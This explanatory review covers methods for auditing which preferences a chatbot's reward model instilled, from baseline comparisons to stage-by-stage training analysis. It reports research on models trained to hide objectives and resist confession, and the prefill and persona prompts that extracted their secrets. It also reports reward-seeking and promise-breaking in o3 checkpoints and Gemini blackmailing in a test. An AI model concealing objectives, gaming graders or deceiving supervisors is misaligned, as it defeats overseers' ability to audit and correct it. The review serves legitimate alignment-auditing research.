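Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026), in *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, looked for rules that companies build into chatbots to serve the companies' own interests. Politically sensitive questions have no agreed neutral answer, so they compared each chatbot with a group of models from other developers. The auditor chooses a target model, a set of baseline models and a subject, then sends all the models the same questions.

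They measure deviation in two ways. The first converts the answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and calculates how far the target's answers lie from the others. The second uses a language model to score each answer for evasiveness and slanted framing. The target's deviation on a question is its score minus the baselines' median score, and its overall deviation is the median across all questions.

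On 100 questions about sensitive Chinese topics, DeepSeek-R1, accessed through DeepSeek's own service, scored 6 or 7 points above the baselines on a ten-point scale, depending on the judge. The version hosted by Amazon didn't stand out from the baselines, and neither version did on sensitive questions about the United States. Similarly, Meta's own chatbot deviated on questions about Meta, but the open version of Llama 4 behind it didn't.

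The comparison between hosts is the most informative part of the study. If both hosts run the same weights, the evasiveness must come from something DeepSeek added around the model, such as a filter or hidden instructions. An auditor who compared DeepSeek's service only with rival chatbots could easily have concluded that the model was rewarded for evasiveness in training.

The choice of baselines also affects what counts as a deviation. Most of the baselines came from Western developers, and Arbabi and Kerschbaum note that Chinese ones could have given different results. When they treated each of the eight models in turn as the target, the distance measure flagged Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Meta's chatbot on the questions about the United States, although the judges found no significant evasiveness in either. The two models' answers were apparently just worded a little differently from the rest.

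Comparing a chatbot with its rivals has a more serious weakness for an auditor of reward models, because it can hide preferences that developers share. If every company's reward model favours lists, all the chatbots may write lists equally often, and the comparison will show no difference. An earlier version of the same chatbot is closer in origin, but comparing the two hides any habit they share, and the result depends on which version is chosen. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 treats tests in the opposite way to Haiku 3.5, but in the same way as Haiku 3.

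Comparing a chatbot with an open pretrained model from the same family can reveal habits that all finished chatbots share, but it also picks up the effects of everything else that happened after pretraining. Pope and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B with a version trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, and confirmed differences in 108 of 135 groups of prompts. The new version was more likely to describe itself as an AI without personal goals and to support human oversight. They suggest that this came from the human feedback used to train DeepSeek's model. If so, the comparison detected the effects of a reward that another company had applied to a different model.

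| Comparison model | Habits it tends to hide | What a difference may reflect |
|---|---|---|
| A rival chatbot | Those that most developers' rewards encourage | Any difference between the companies' data, training and instructions |
| An earlier version | Those that both versions share | Anything the developer changed between releases |
| An open pretrained model of the same family | Few | SFT, distillation and rewards together |
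| The same model on another host | Everything learned in shared training | Filters, instructions or later training |
| The reference model | Those already established by SFT | Training against the reward, including habits that merely accompanied high scores |

### How far does a difference go towards showing a reward?

If the auditor has the reference model, a confirmed sentence can do more than name a habit. Suppose a feature is either present or absent, the trained policy shows it with probability $p$ and the reference model with probability $q$. If the judge answers "neither" whenever both answers have the feature or both lack it, the ratio of correct to incorrect verdicts is

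$$\frac{\text{accuracy}}{1 - \text{accuracy}} = \frac{p\,(1-q)}{q\,(1-p)} = e^{b/\beta}$$

The middle expression is the ratio of the two models' odds. The last step uses the earlier formula for an ideal policy and a feature with a fixed bonus $b$. When bullets rise from 20% of answers to 60%, the judge finds a difference in 56% of pairs and attributes it correctly in 86% of those. The ratio of 0.86 to 0.14 is about 6, which gives the bonus of 1.79β calculated earlier from the percentages. Because each comparison uses answers to the same prompt, the result holds even if the reference model's use of bullets varies between prompts.

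Accuracy is therefore a better guide to the strength of a preference than frequency or the combined score. The combined score ranks the Gemini preview's headings (0.35) well above its tables (0.11), but the accuracies imply a shift in log-odds of about 3.3 for tables and only 0.8 for headings. The counts of tables give a similar shift, 3.1. The accuracy estimate for tables is rough because it comes from only 57 verdicts, 55 of them correct, and the true shift could be anywhere from about 2 to 5.4. The estimate for headings is even less reliable because the judge compared how much each answer used headings, not just whether it had any.

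These shifts can't be read as reward bonuses, because outsiders have no reason to think the stable Gemini version was the preview's reference model. High accuracy doesn't solve this problem. Harmful advice had an accuracy of 100% for the fine-tuned Qwen, but the model learned it from examples, without a reward model. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes another model that answered English prompts in Russian because its fine-tuning data paired translated prompts with untranslated answers.

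A difference between two models' outputs is better evidence of a reward if it matches a preference found independently in reward models or human votes. Llama 3 formats heavily and seldom comments on ethics, which fits what Movva and colleagues found in LMArena votes, where formatting helped an answer and refusals hurt it. Llama 3's reward plausibly favoured both traits, but Dunlap and colleagues compared the model with ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, so the differences could equally come from how those companies trained theirs. Similarly, the rise in Gemini's tables from 0.7% to 13.9% would look the same whether Google rewarded tables, added examples that contained them or changed a hidden instruction.

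## Can an auditor find out by questioning the model about its training?

Asking a chatbot about its training can reveal what its training data contained on the subject, but it is a much poorer way to find out what a hidden reward model favoured. Training data seldom describes the reward model, and a chatbot can describe a fictional reward as fluently as a real one. Auditors still have a reason to ask, because comparing outputs doesn't establish what caused a habit. Researchers have tested how well this questioning works on models in which they planted hidden traits.

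### Anthropic's auditing game

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues) describes a game that Anthropic ran in 2025. The researchers first invented 52 reward-model biases. For example, reward models supposedly gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to answers that recommended seeing a doctor. A language model then wrote blog posts, paper abstracts, company memos and other documents that treated these biases as established facts, some citing a fictional Oxford study. The researchers continued the pretraining of Claude 3.5 Haiku on these documents. Afterwards the model could describe the biases, but it exploited them no more than before.

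Next they trained it to exploit 47 of the biases, through SFT and then reinforcement learning against a simulated reward model. The simulated reward model had those 47 biases and neither rewarded nor penalised the behaviours associated with the other five. The model began to exploit all 52. One of the five was a supposed preference for poems that end with a stanza about the poem itself. The model had been trained on text describing this preference, but had never been rewarded for ending poems that way.

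The researchers also tested biases the model had never read about in training. They gave it several news articles, including one reporting that reward models favour blocks of computer code, and asked it about a different article, on solar panels. The trained model sometimes put its answer in an unnecessary code block. Articles that attributed such preferences to mathematicians or academic reviewers had less effect. Marks and colleagues conclude that the model had learned a general objective of doing whatever it believes reward models rate highly. A model's "belief" here means information from its training or its prompt that affects what it does. When the researchers left out the invented documents, the rest of the training produced much less of this behaviour.

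The five unrewarded biases show that inferring a reward model's preferences from outputs can mislead. An auditor who compared this model with an earlier version would find more self-referential poems, and the formula for the implicit reward would assign them a bonus, although the actual reward model gave them none.

At first the model sometimes revealed its objective when asked to explain its behaviour, so the researchers trained it not to. They made one of the 47 biases a severe penalty for acknowledging that reward-model errors might affect a language model's behaviour. The reinforcement learning also included prompts designed to make the model reveal its objective.

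### What the four teams found

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how Anthropic had trained it. They were to look for anything concerning, then explain the self-referential poems and list other behaviours with the same cause. A report counted as correct if it traced the poems to the model's knowledge of reward-model biases and identified more than 90% of those biases.

| Team | Access | Hours with someone at work | Found the hidden objective? |
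|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | 1.5 | Yes |
| 2 | Weights and training data | 11 | Yes |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | 6 | Yes |
| 4 | Prompts and answers only | More than 14 | No |

The three successful teams all found the invented documents, which made up 0.01% of the 4.5 million pretraining texts they had received. A researcher on Team 1 found them by giving the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and looking at which SAE features became active. One feature responded to text about reward-model biases, and the training texts that activated it included the documents. Looking inside the model may not have been necessary, because when the researchers later searched the training data for texts similar in meaning to that sentence, one of the invented documents was the 20th result.

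Team 3 used only prompts and the training data. It wrote the start of the model's answer, including a made-up heading for private notes and the words "As I plan my response, I should remember not to mention", and sampled hundreds of continuations. Some mentioned reward models and an Oxford study. The team was about to search the data for those terms when it found the documents by searching for the name of a fictional person in one of the training examples.

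Team 4, a group of researchers from outside Anthropic, spent more than 70 hours in total but never explained the poems correctly and identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours. They came close when they asked the model to rate its own sycophancy from 1 to 10, and it answered 8.5 on average. But people usually take sycophancy to mean flattering the user, and the rating is hard to interpret without an earlier version of the model's answer to the same question.

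Marks and colleagues think Team 4 had too many possible explanations to consider. In particular, it couldn't rule out that Anthropic had trained each odd behaviour directly. A team with the training data could often have ruled this out, because the data contained no examples of some of the behaviours.

Yet prompting alone could have solved the game. When asked about the Oxford study on reward-model biases, the model would describe it and list all 52 biases, but Team 4 didn't know about the study.

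### What prompting could have revealed

After the game, the researchers measured how often different kinds of prompt brought out the secret:

- Beginning the model's answer for it, with the words that Team 3 used, produced a mention of RLHF or reward models in 11% of samples and a description of specific trained behaviours in 16%. This worked even though the secrecy training had included similar attacks.
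- Having the model write the user's messages as well as its own produced information about the biases in 11 of 900 conversations, or 1.2%. The model's own answers gave it away in only 0.2%.
- Having the model continue a plain text about an assistant with strange habits produced it in 57 of 500 samples, or 11.4%.

Marks and colleagues suggest that having the model write as someone else works because the secrecy training applied only to what it wrote as an assistant. Some programming interfaces offer these three options, but an ordinary chat window offers none of them.

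For an auditor who has them, even the lowest rate isn't much of an obstacle. At 1.2%, about 250 samples give a 95% chance of at least one revealing text. Recognising that text is harder. Team 3 also sampled from an empty prompt and got some long passages that briefly mentioned reward-model biases, but didn't notice the mentions.

### Knowledge of the reward, or of documents about it?

In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the training on Llama 3.3 70B with the same documents. They replaced SFT and reinforcement learning with DPO on pairs of answers in which one exploited more of the biases than the other. The model also exploited biases that they had held out of the DPO stage.

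Before its secrecy training, the model readily explained its behaviour. In one conversation it gave an efficiency figure both as a percentage and as odds, and recommended some documentaries. When asked why, it attributed these choices to biased reward models and cited the Oxford study. That study never existed, so the model was at least partly repeating what it had read. Its explanation still sounds like insight into its own training, and the DPO stage had favoured habits of this kind.

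The model mentioned reward models even before any training had favoured the biases. At that stage it had only read the documents, and the mentions appeared when it was made to write the user's messages or continue a plain text. An auditor who took these mentions as evidence of a biased reward would have been wrong.

After secrecy training, the model almost never confessed, even when the automated questioner had been given the secret or could begin the model's answer. Having the model write as the user or continue plain text also stopped working, though both had worked in Anthropic's original experiment. An SAE feature became active wherever the model exploited a bias, for instance at a needless decimal place or a film recommendation. Only someone with the weights could have seen this, and Sheshadri and colleagues didn't test whether it would have led an auditor to the objective.

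Real reward-model biases seldom come with documents that describe them. OpenAI didn't know that its Nerdy reward favoured goblins until it compared the scores, so GPT-5.4's training data is unlikely to have mentioned the bias. Marks and colleagues warn that language models may struggle to describe what their training data never states, although they also cite more optimistic work.

Well-known biases cause the opposite problem. Many papers describe RLHF producing long and flattering answers, and a chatbot trained on those papers could attribute its own long answers to its reward model even if that reward model penalised length.

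### Automated auditors

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark with the same lead author as the replication, gives some idea of how much the documents matter. Its 56 models each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, deference to mistaken users and a slant towards Russia's interests. For each behaviour, the researchers trained some models on 40,000 documents that described it and others on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated it. They then trained all the models not to confess. The milder version of this training taught models to imitate evasive answers, and the stricter one also penalised confessions.

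An AI investigator built on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model in 16 runs with each set of tools. It ended each run with ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right, a generous standard.

| What the investigator could use | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus continuations of plain text | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus user messages written by the model | 53.2% |
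| Chat, plus answers that the auditor begins | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus changes to internal activity meant to make the model honest | 22.3% |

The three prompting techniques in the table relied on a second language model to write a varied set of prompts. Without that help, the investigator did no better with these techniques than with ordinary chat. White-box tools, which read or change a model's internal activity, were less useful. On average, they raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained models with the milder secrecy training, but lowered it by nearly 4 percentage points on models with the stricter training.

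The models' training affected the results more than most of the tools did. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on document-trained models with the milder secrecy training, but in 22.2% on demonstration-trained models with the stricter kind. Having the model continue plain text worked in more than 80% of runs on the document-trained models. On the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

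Training against a reward is more like learning from demonstrations, because it reinforces examples of a behaviour without describing it. The lower figures are therefore probably the better guide to how well these tools would uncover a habit learned from a reward model. Even these may be too low, because the models in AuditBench were trained to keep their behaviours secret, and developers have no obvious reason to train a chatbot to hide its tendency to write lists. Before the secrecy training, the AuditBench models often disclosed their behaviours when asked directly.

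But the investigator only had to name a behaviour, which is a habit claim, and not its cause. No reward model had produced any of the behaviours. Many of the investigator's successes also didn't depend on confessions, since it could recognise flattery and self-promotion by reading ordinary answers.

Habits that appear only in narrow circumstances are harder to find. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) tested models trained to serve a particular party's interests under a specific condition. Five black-box techniques detected the loyalty in 0% of attempts unless the auditor knew whom the model served. Knowing only the condition was not enough. An automated auditor called Petri also missed the loyalty, because its conversations never triggered the behaviour.

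### What the reward favoured and what the model believes it favoured

The model in Anthropic's game wrote the poems because of a belief about rewards, though no reward had favoured them. So whether a model does whatever it believes its grader favours is a separate question from what the reward favoured. The grader is whatever scores the model's work, such as a reward model, a test program or a monitor. Researchers call the tendency to act on beliefs about the grader reward-seeking.

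Reward-seeking is easy to confuse with reward hacking, and Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, uses examples to distinguish them. An AI playing a boat-racing game hacked its reward by steering in circles because this earned points, but it wasn't reward-seeking because it had no concept of a reward. A coding model is reward-seeking without reward hacking if it considers faking its test results and refrains only because a grader would probably notice.

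Meinke is a co-author of the main attempt to measure reward-seeking. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study from Apollo Research and OpenAI, changed what a model believed about its grader and watched whether its behaviour followed. They couldn't rely on stating the grader's preference in the prompt, because capable models may recognise this as a test. GPT-5.5 did so in one case, and wrote its code in the style that the prompt attributed to users. The researchers therefore changed the belief through fine-tuning:

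1. They chose two styles that exclude each other, such as two ways of building a list in Python, and two authorities, such as the grader and the user.
2. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on invented documents in which the grader prefers style A and the user prefers style B. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks and counted how often each used style A.

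The measure of reward-seeking is the difference between the two copies:

$$\text{gap} = P(A \mid \text{grader prefers } A) - P(A \mid \text{grader prefers } B)$$

A positive gap means the model favors the grader's preference over the user's, and a negative gap means the reverse. If the documents only made style A more prominent, the effect would be the same for both copies and would cancel out.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 taken from its reinforcement learning, without safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the average gap in the grader's favour tended to grow during training. Gaps between authorities other than the grader changed little, so the model wasn't simply becoming more responsive to whatever its documents described.

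They found a similar change with honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could complete its task only by breaking the promise. A late checkpoint broke it 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9% when they described one that rewards honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late checkpoint had already broken the promise about 87% of the time before it read any documents, so only the belief that the grader rewards honesty changed how honest it was.

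The method also gave plausible results on two open-weight models that a separate organisation, Redwood Research, had trained to cheat on coding tests. This training raised the average gap from 33 points to 86 in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

An outsider can't apply this test to an ordinary closed chatbot, because it requires permission to fine-tune the model, and tracking the trend requires checkpoints from training. The test also doesn't show what the real grader favoured, since the researchers made up the preferences in the documents. A large gap still makes it harder to infer a reward from outputs, because it means the model's behaviour depends partly on beliefs that may be false.

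It is also unclear how common reward-seeking is. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with public checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and did not reproduce the effect. This was a course project on one model, and OpenAI's training run was probably much larger, so it doesn't refute the o3 result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't have to produce reward-seeking. The code and outputs are public, so others can check them for mistakes.

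*Tracing Eval Awareness Emergence Through Training of Olmo 3* reports that about three extra weeks of this training roughly doubled how often a 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo remarked that it was being tested. This is a related change, but a model can notice a test without trying to please the grader.

### How much is a self-report worth?

Suppose a chatbot tells an auditor that its reward model favoured bullets. The value of this statement depends on how much more likely the chatbot is to make it if it is true:

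$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{statement} \mid \text{bullets favoured})}{P(\text{statement} \mid \text{bullets not favoured})}$$

A chatbot trained on text about RLHF might blame its reward model 60% of the time if the claim is true and 50% of the time if it is false. An auditor who initially gave the claim a 50% chance of being true should raise that to only about 55% after hearing it from the chatbot. Asking again doesn't help much, because every answer draws on the same training text. None of these studies measured both probabilities for a preference that a real reward model had, so we don't know how much a real self-report should change an auditor's estimate.

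Denials can be even weaker evidence. When researchers asked Marks and colleagues' model about its goals, its answers revealed its hidden objective in 0.2% of conversations. A model without a hidden objective would never reveal one, so a conversation with no confession should multiply the odds of a hidden objective by 0.998.

Reading the model's written reasoning helps only partly. In tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, the o3 checkpoints mentioned a grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took the action the grader would favour in 39–42%. So in at least 7% of transcripts, they took that action without mentioning a grader in their reasoning. Højmark and colleagues add that even when a model reasons about its grader, the reasoning often doesn't lead clearly to what it does next.

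Attempts to make a model more candid can produce false confessions. In AuditBench, researchers steered models' internal activity towards honesty, but the models often admitted to misbehaviour they didn't have. The investigator wasted time on these false confessions, which helps explain why it did worse with steering than with ordinary chat.

Self-reports are more useful as a source of ideas to test. One of the benchmark's hidden behaviours was to give Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback but treat everyone else normally. Ordinary chat rarely uncovered it. When models with this behaviour wrote the user's messages, they invented users who worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared the models' answers to users from different AI companies, and identified the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on a document-trained model and 14 of 16 on a demonstration-trained one.

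An auditor of a reward model could similarly ask the chatbot which features make raters or reward models score an answer higher, then count each feature in the chatbot's answers and in the reference model's. Comparing the counts would show whether training had made a feature more common, even if the chatbot had named it only because it had read about it.

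## How can an auditor tell a reward model's preference from other causes?

An auditor who can only send prompts can often find out whether a habit comes from an instruction added to the chatbot. It is much harder to find out whether the habit comes from a reward, from example answers or from pretraining, because all three shape the same probabilities of the model's answers. The most reliable way to separate them is to compare versions of the model saved after each stage of training, but developers of commercial chatbots rarely release those versions.

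The causes do predict different things, and an auditor can check some of the predictions.

| Possible cause of a habit | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Pretraining text | The pretrained model already leans that way, and so do other developers' models built on it |
| Example answers (SFT) | The habit is present at the end of SFT, before any training against a reward |
| A teacher model | The habit resembles the teacher's and changes if another model writes the examples |
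| A system prompt, filter or setting | The habit changes when the instruction, host or setting changes |
| One reward | The habit grows during training against that reward, and answers that show it score higher |
| Several rewards together | The habit is stronger on some kinds of task, or changes when the developer alters a different reward |

A habit can have more than one of these causes. The habit of mentioning goblins in OpenAI's models began with a reward, and could then reach later models through example answers in their training data.

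### A reward calculated where no reward model was at work

The formula for the implicit reward gives a value even when neither of the two models was trained from the other with a reward, and an auditor cannot tell from the value alone whether such training took place.

The clearest case is in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, which calculated the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama. In all 21 pairings of Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, this reward ranked "Freedom" above "Love" as the greatest thing ever. "Love" was always among the bottom two tokens, and the gap mostly widened as the models got larger. Auditors usually take such consistency as a sign that they have found something real. Here it reflects a real difference between the two model families, but Meta didn't make Llama by training Gemma, so no one used this reward to produce Llama.

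The study's test with ten authority words, such as "obedience" and "duty", is closer to an audit because one model was trained from the other. The researchers used plain SFT on 360 short examples, with no reward model. On fresh prompts in the same format, the weighted score ranked all ten words in its top ten. An auditor would have described the change correctly but might well have attributed it to a reward model's preference for authority.

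A clear result from the formula supports a claim about the trained model's habits. To support a claim about the reward model's preferences, the auditor also needs evidence that training against a reward caused the change.

A match between the calculated reward and open reward models can mislead an auditor, as the rest of the study shows. When both favour the same feature, the evidence that the hidden reward model prefers it can seem stronger than it is.

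The researchers examined ten leading open reward models, some built on Gemma and some on Llama. They had the models score one-word answers to 54 versions of a question about the best or worst thing in the world, using words from two published lists. One list, from psychology, separates agency (words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "capability") from communion (words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends"). On questions about the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and ranked communion words lower. On questions about the worst thing, the pattern reversed. On the other list, which covers moral values, the Llama-based models gave higher ranks to words about authority and fairness, and the Gemma-based models to words about care, loyalty and sanctity.

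The Gemma-based and Llama-based models differ in degree. Among the ten top-scoring tokens, the Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words. Both groups scored "love" and related words near the top.

The same split appeared in the probabilities of the pretrained Gemma and Llama models, before any developer had tuned them. To rule out differences in the human comparisons as the cause, the researchers trained their own reward models from each family with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then persisted. In further runs, the two families became close only with roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. Even then, reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from the Llama-based ones. Two reward models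 from other developers, trained by a different method on more than 630,000 comparisons, also showed a striking gap.

If an auditor calculates from outputs that Llama's reward favoured agency, and checks this against several Llama-based reward models, those models will agree because they and the chatbot were built on the same base model. A reward model from a different family would be a better check, and human votes would be better still.

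Pretraining can also influence the policy through the reward model. Developers usually start a reward model from a language model, often one related to the policy, so its scores can reflect a leaning from pretraining and push the policy further in that direction. An auditor who attributed the leaning to the reward model would be right about what training favoured, even if no human rater had that preference.

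### Habits that arrive with the example answers

*SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, a 2026 study by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, examined which stage of training gave Gemini its safety-related behaviour. The team put the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash through only supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on Gemini's own mixture of examples, then compared them with the production versions, which had also been through reinforcement learning.

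The two sets of models scored about the same on needless refusals, unsafe answers, choices in ethical dilemmas, remarks about being in a test, and cheating on a programming task, as well as on answers to 50,000 anonymised user prompts. The team had expected them to differ. It doesn't claim the result holds for other companies' models, and it says future versions of Gemini may differ. The comparison also doesn't separate the effects of pretraining and SFT, and it covers safety behaviour more than style. Still, anyone who had attributed these traits to Gemini's reward models would probably have been wrong about most of them.

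In the team's next update, Engels and Nanda investigated where in the SFT data such traits come from. They chose three of Gemini's traits: it expresses negative emotion when someone repeatedly tells it that it is wrong, it doubts that the year is 2026, and it resorts to blackmail in a contrived test scenario. They compared Gemini's pipeline with that of Olmo 3, an Allen Institute for AI model that has public training data and didn't show these traits after SFT. They used the same pretrained model, Gemini 3 Flash, and the same 10,000 Olmo prompts throughout, and changed only the source of the answers.

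The new model doubted the date and blackmailed when trained on answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but largely did neither when trained on Olmo's original answers, which two other companies' models had written. When the answers came from Kimi K2.5 or GLM 5.1, its results broadly followed those models' own scores. Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the prompts changed and hardly depended on which model wrote the answers, so the Gemini prompts, or Gemini's answers to them, probably matter more for that trait.

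Engels and Nanda could also narrow down the examples responsible. For the date, the 734 prompts where either model's answer mentioned a date were enough: with Gemini's answers on those and Olmo's on the rest, the doubt appeared, and with the reverse it disappeared. For blackmail, 540 prompts that had led to role-play did the same. Their explanation is that Gemini tends to play roles, and that a model which learns this also plays the blackmailer when a scenario invites it. Nothing in that account requires an example of blackmail, let alone a reward for it. (Olmo is a slightly flattering comparison here, since it rarely noticed the opportunity to blackmail.)

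Even if an auditor traces a habit to a teacher model, a reward model may still be the original cause. Engels and Nanda point out that a behaviour is easier to pass on once a teacher has acquired it, for example through reinforcement learning. The auditor would then need to examine the teacher's reward model, which may belong to another company.

### How much changes at each stage?

Where a developer publishes a version of the model after each stage, an auditor can divide up a habit's growth exactly. If $L$ is the log-odds of the habit, the changes add:

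$$L_{\text{final}} - L_{\text{pretrained}} = \Delta L_{\text{SFT}} + \Delta L_{\text{DPO}} + \Delta L_{\text{RL}}$$

In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 models 96 requests for a single word, such as "Name a tree", and found that the models mostly chose the same word. "Oak" made up 95% of the trees named. Parikh then ran the requests on open models at successive stages of training and measured how often they gave the popular answer at each stage.

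Olmo 3.1 32B's share of conventional answers was 23% after pretraining, 54% after SFT, 58% after DPO and 57% after reinforcement learning. The log-odds rose by 1.37 at SFT and by 0.16 at DPO, then fell by 0.04 at reinforcement learning. An auditor who had only the pretrained and final models would calculate an implicit bonus of 1.49β for conventional answers, although 92% of it came from SFT.

Comparing against the wrong starting point can even reverse the sign of the inferred preference. When Parikh asked the 105 models to pick a word, 46% of the answers were "serendipity". The pretrained Olmo 3.1 never chose it in 199 attempts, but the model chose it 14% of the time after SFT, 7% after DPO and 2% after reinforcement learning. Training seems to have favoured "serendipity" slightly, if at all, relative to the pretrained model, but the stages after SFT lowered its log-odds by about 2. This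 is one word in one pipeline, and two smaller pipelines didn't produce it at any stage.

Another problem is that pretrained models often fail to answer, so part of the jump at SFT comes from the model learning to reply to requests. Parikh avoided this by reading the probabilities of a few popular answers directly. On that measure, the pretrained Olmo 3.1 already ranked the most popular answer first in 68% of categories. SFT didn't raise the figure, which means the preference came from pretraining and SFT made it visible.

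Experiments on Olmo 3 7B support the same conclusion. In *Data Filtering Works a Lot Worse Than You Would Expect*, Rosser and Lee fine-tuned a late pretraining checkpoint on a small sample of Olmo's SFT data. For habits such as using bold type, presenting both sides of an argument and telling users that their feelings are valid, they removed the 10% or 25% of examples that seemed most responsible and trained again. For most habits, this worked no better than removing examples at random. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples combined "valid" with words like "feelings", yet removing a tenth of the data didn't make the phrase any rarer. Removing bold type from every example didn't change the share of answers that used it. A model trained only on coding problems still presented both sides of an argument.

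Refusals were the exception, since removing the right examples did reduce them. Rosser and Lee suspect that the other habits are mostly part of a chatbot-like manner the model had already picked up, partly from older chat examples in its late pretraining data. Their fine-tuning was a simplified imitation of the full process, so some of these findings may not apply to it. A habit can become more common at SFT without being in the SFT examples, in which case an auditor who searches those examples for it would find nothing.

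### Do raters favour the words that chatbots overuse?

The best-known habits of this kind are overused words. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), Juzek and Ward studied chatbots' frequent use of "delve" but did not settle its cause. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), they looked for the influence of human feedback by comparing the pretrained and finished versions of Llama 3.2 3B. They gave both versions the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts written in 2020 and had them continue the text.

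The finished model used "underscore" as a verb 125 times per million words, compared with 4 for the pretrained model. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51, though the lower figure comes from only one or two occurrences. Of the 814 words that the finished model used significantly more often, 813 were also more common in its text than in the real second halves of the abstracts.

The evidence so far shows only that the model has a habit. To connect that habit to feedback, Juzek and Ward generated pairs of abstracts of equal length on the same subject, one with many of the overused words and one with few. They recruited raters from countries in Africa and Southeast Asia, where companies often hire people for this work. In 4,039 usable ratings, raters preferred the version with more of the words 52.4% of the time.

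The preference is real but small. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, it corresponds to a bonus of about 0.1 points. "Underscore" became 29 times as common, and even if that single word earned the entire bonus, the ideal policy would use it that much more only if the penalty coefficient β were about 0.03. Weak penalties and repeated rounds of training could explain the increase, and so could a contribution from SFT.

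Juzek and Ward acknowledge that human feedback is not the only difference between the pretrained and finished Llama, but argue that none of the other steps is known to cause overuse of words. Parikh's stage-by-stage results weaken this argument, because "serendipity" appeared with SFT and preference training made it rarer.

In the same experiment, raters chose the word-heavy version only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% for the other pairs. These raters seem to have disliked the word with the largest measured increase, perhaps because people had come to recognise it as a chatbot's word.

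The evidence that preference training is the cause is stronger for a Mandarin construction that means "not X, but Y". *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) calls RLHF "probably the decisive" source of the English equivalent. For the Mandarin construction, Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026) found in *Not X, but When* that five commercial models used it between 2.5 and 9.2 times as densely as human writers. They also had five open reward models compare answers containing it with versions that reordered the contrast as "Y, not X". Where the context didn't call for the construction, three of the reward models still preferred the original in 68–77% of comparisons, excluding ties. A fourth preferred the original less strongly, and the fifth preferred the reordered version.

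The training data matches the preference of most of the reward models. In Tulu 3's training comparisons, the preferred answers were 14.7% more likely than the rejected ones to contain the construction, and in Olmo 2's they were 26.5% more likely. The construction's density rose at SFT in all five open model families the researchers followed, and rose again at DPO in both families with a published DPO version.

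Even so, Peng and colleagues do not conclude that preference training is the cause, and they are right not to. The construction was already becoming more common at SFT. Ten of the twelve open checkpoints also used it less often than people do, so their training pipelines don't explain its frequency in commercial models. Peng and colleagues propose training several models from the same SFT version, adding the construction to the preference data or removing it, and changing nothing else.

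### Growth during reinforcement learning isn't proof either

Experiments with meaningless rewards suggest that a habit's growth during reinforcement learning is not enough to show that the reward model prefers it, even if an auditor compares the model from just before and just after that training and the growth is clear.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews a dispute that began when researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. Its accuracy on the MATH-500 test rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for rewards based on correctness. Llama and Olmo 2 models gained little or got worse.

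One explanation is that clipping, a limit on the size of each update, amplifies whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen already tended to reason in a style resembling computer code. If this explanation is right, an auditor who compared the model before and after training would see more of this style and calculate a bonus for it, even though the reward had no preference. A rival explanation is that Qwen's earlier training data included the test problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen could reconstruct the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. The question is still unsettled, and other researchers think that the bias from clipping is too small to matter and point to the strength of the starting model.

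*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports that two versions of the same model can change by different amounts when trained on identical answers with identical random rewards. The size of a change therefore depends partly on the starting model. A control run with random rewards would show how much a habit grows without any preference in the rewards, but only an auditor who can repeat the training can run one.

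### Which tests can an outsider run?

| Test | Which causes it helps to separate | Can an outsider run it on a closed chatbot? |
|---|---|---|
| Change the personality or system prompt | Instructions from training | Yes, but hidden instructions may remain |
| Turn reasoning off, or use another host | Settings and filters from training | Sometimes |
| Compare successive versions | Recent changes from older ones | Yes, while both are available |
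| Test the pretrained model | Pretraining from everything later | Only if the developer has released it |
| Test the suspected teacher | Copying from other causes | Only if the teacher is known and available |
| Compare versions from each stage | SFT from training against a reward | No |
| Retrain with different examples, preferences or rewards | Any of the causes | No |
| Compare reward scores with and without the habit | A reward's preference from accidental growth | No |

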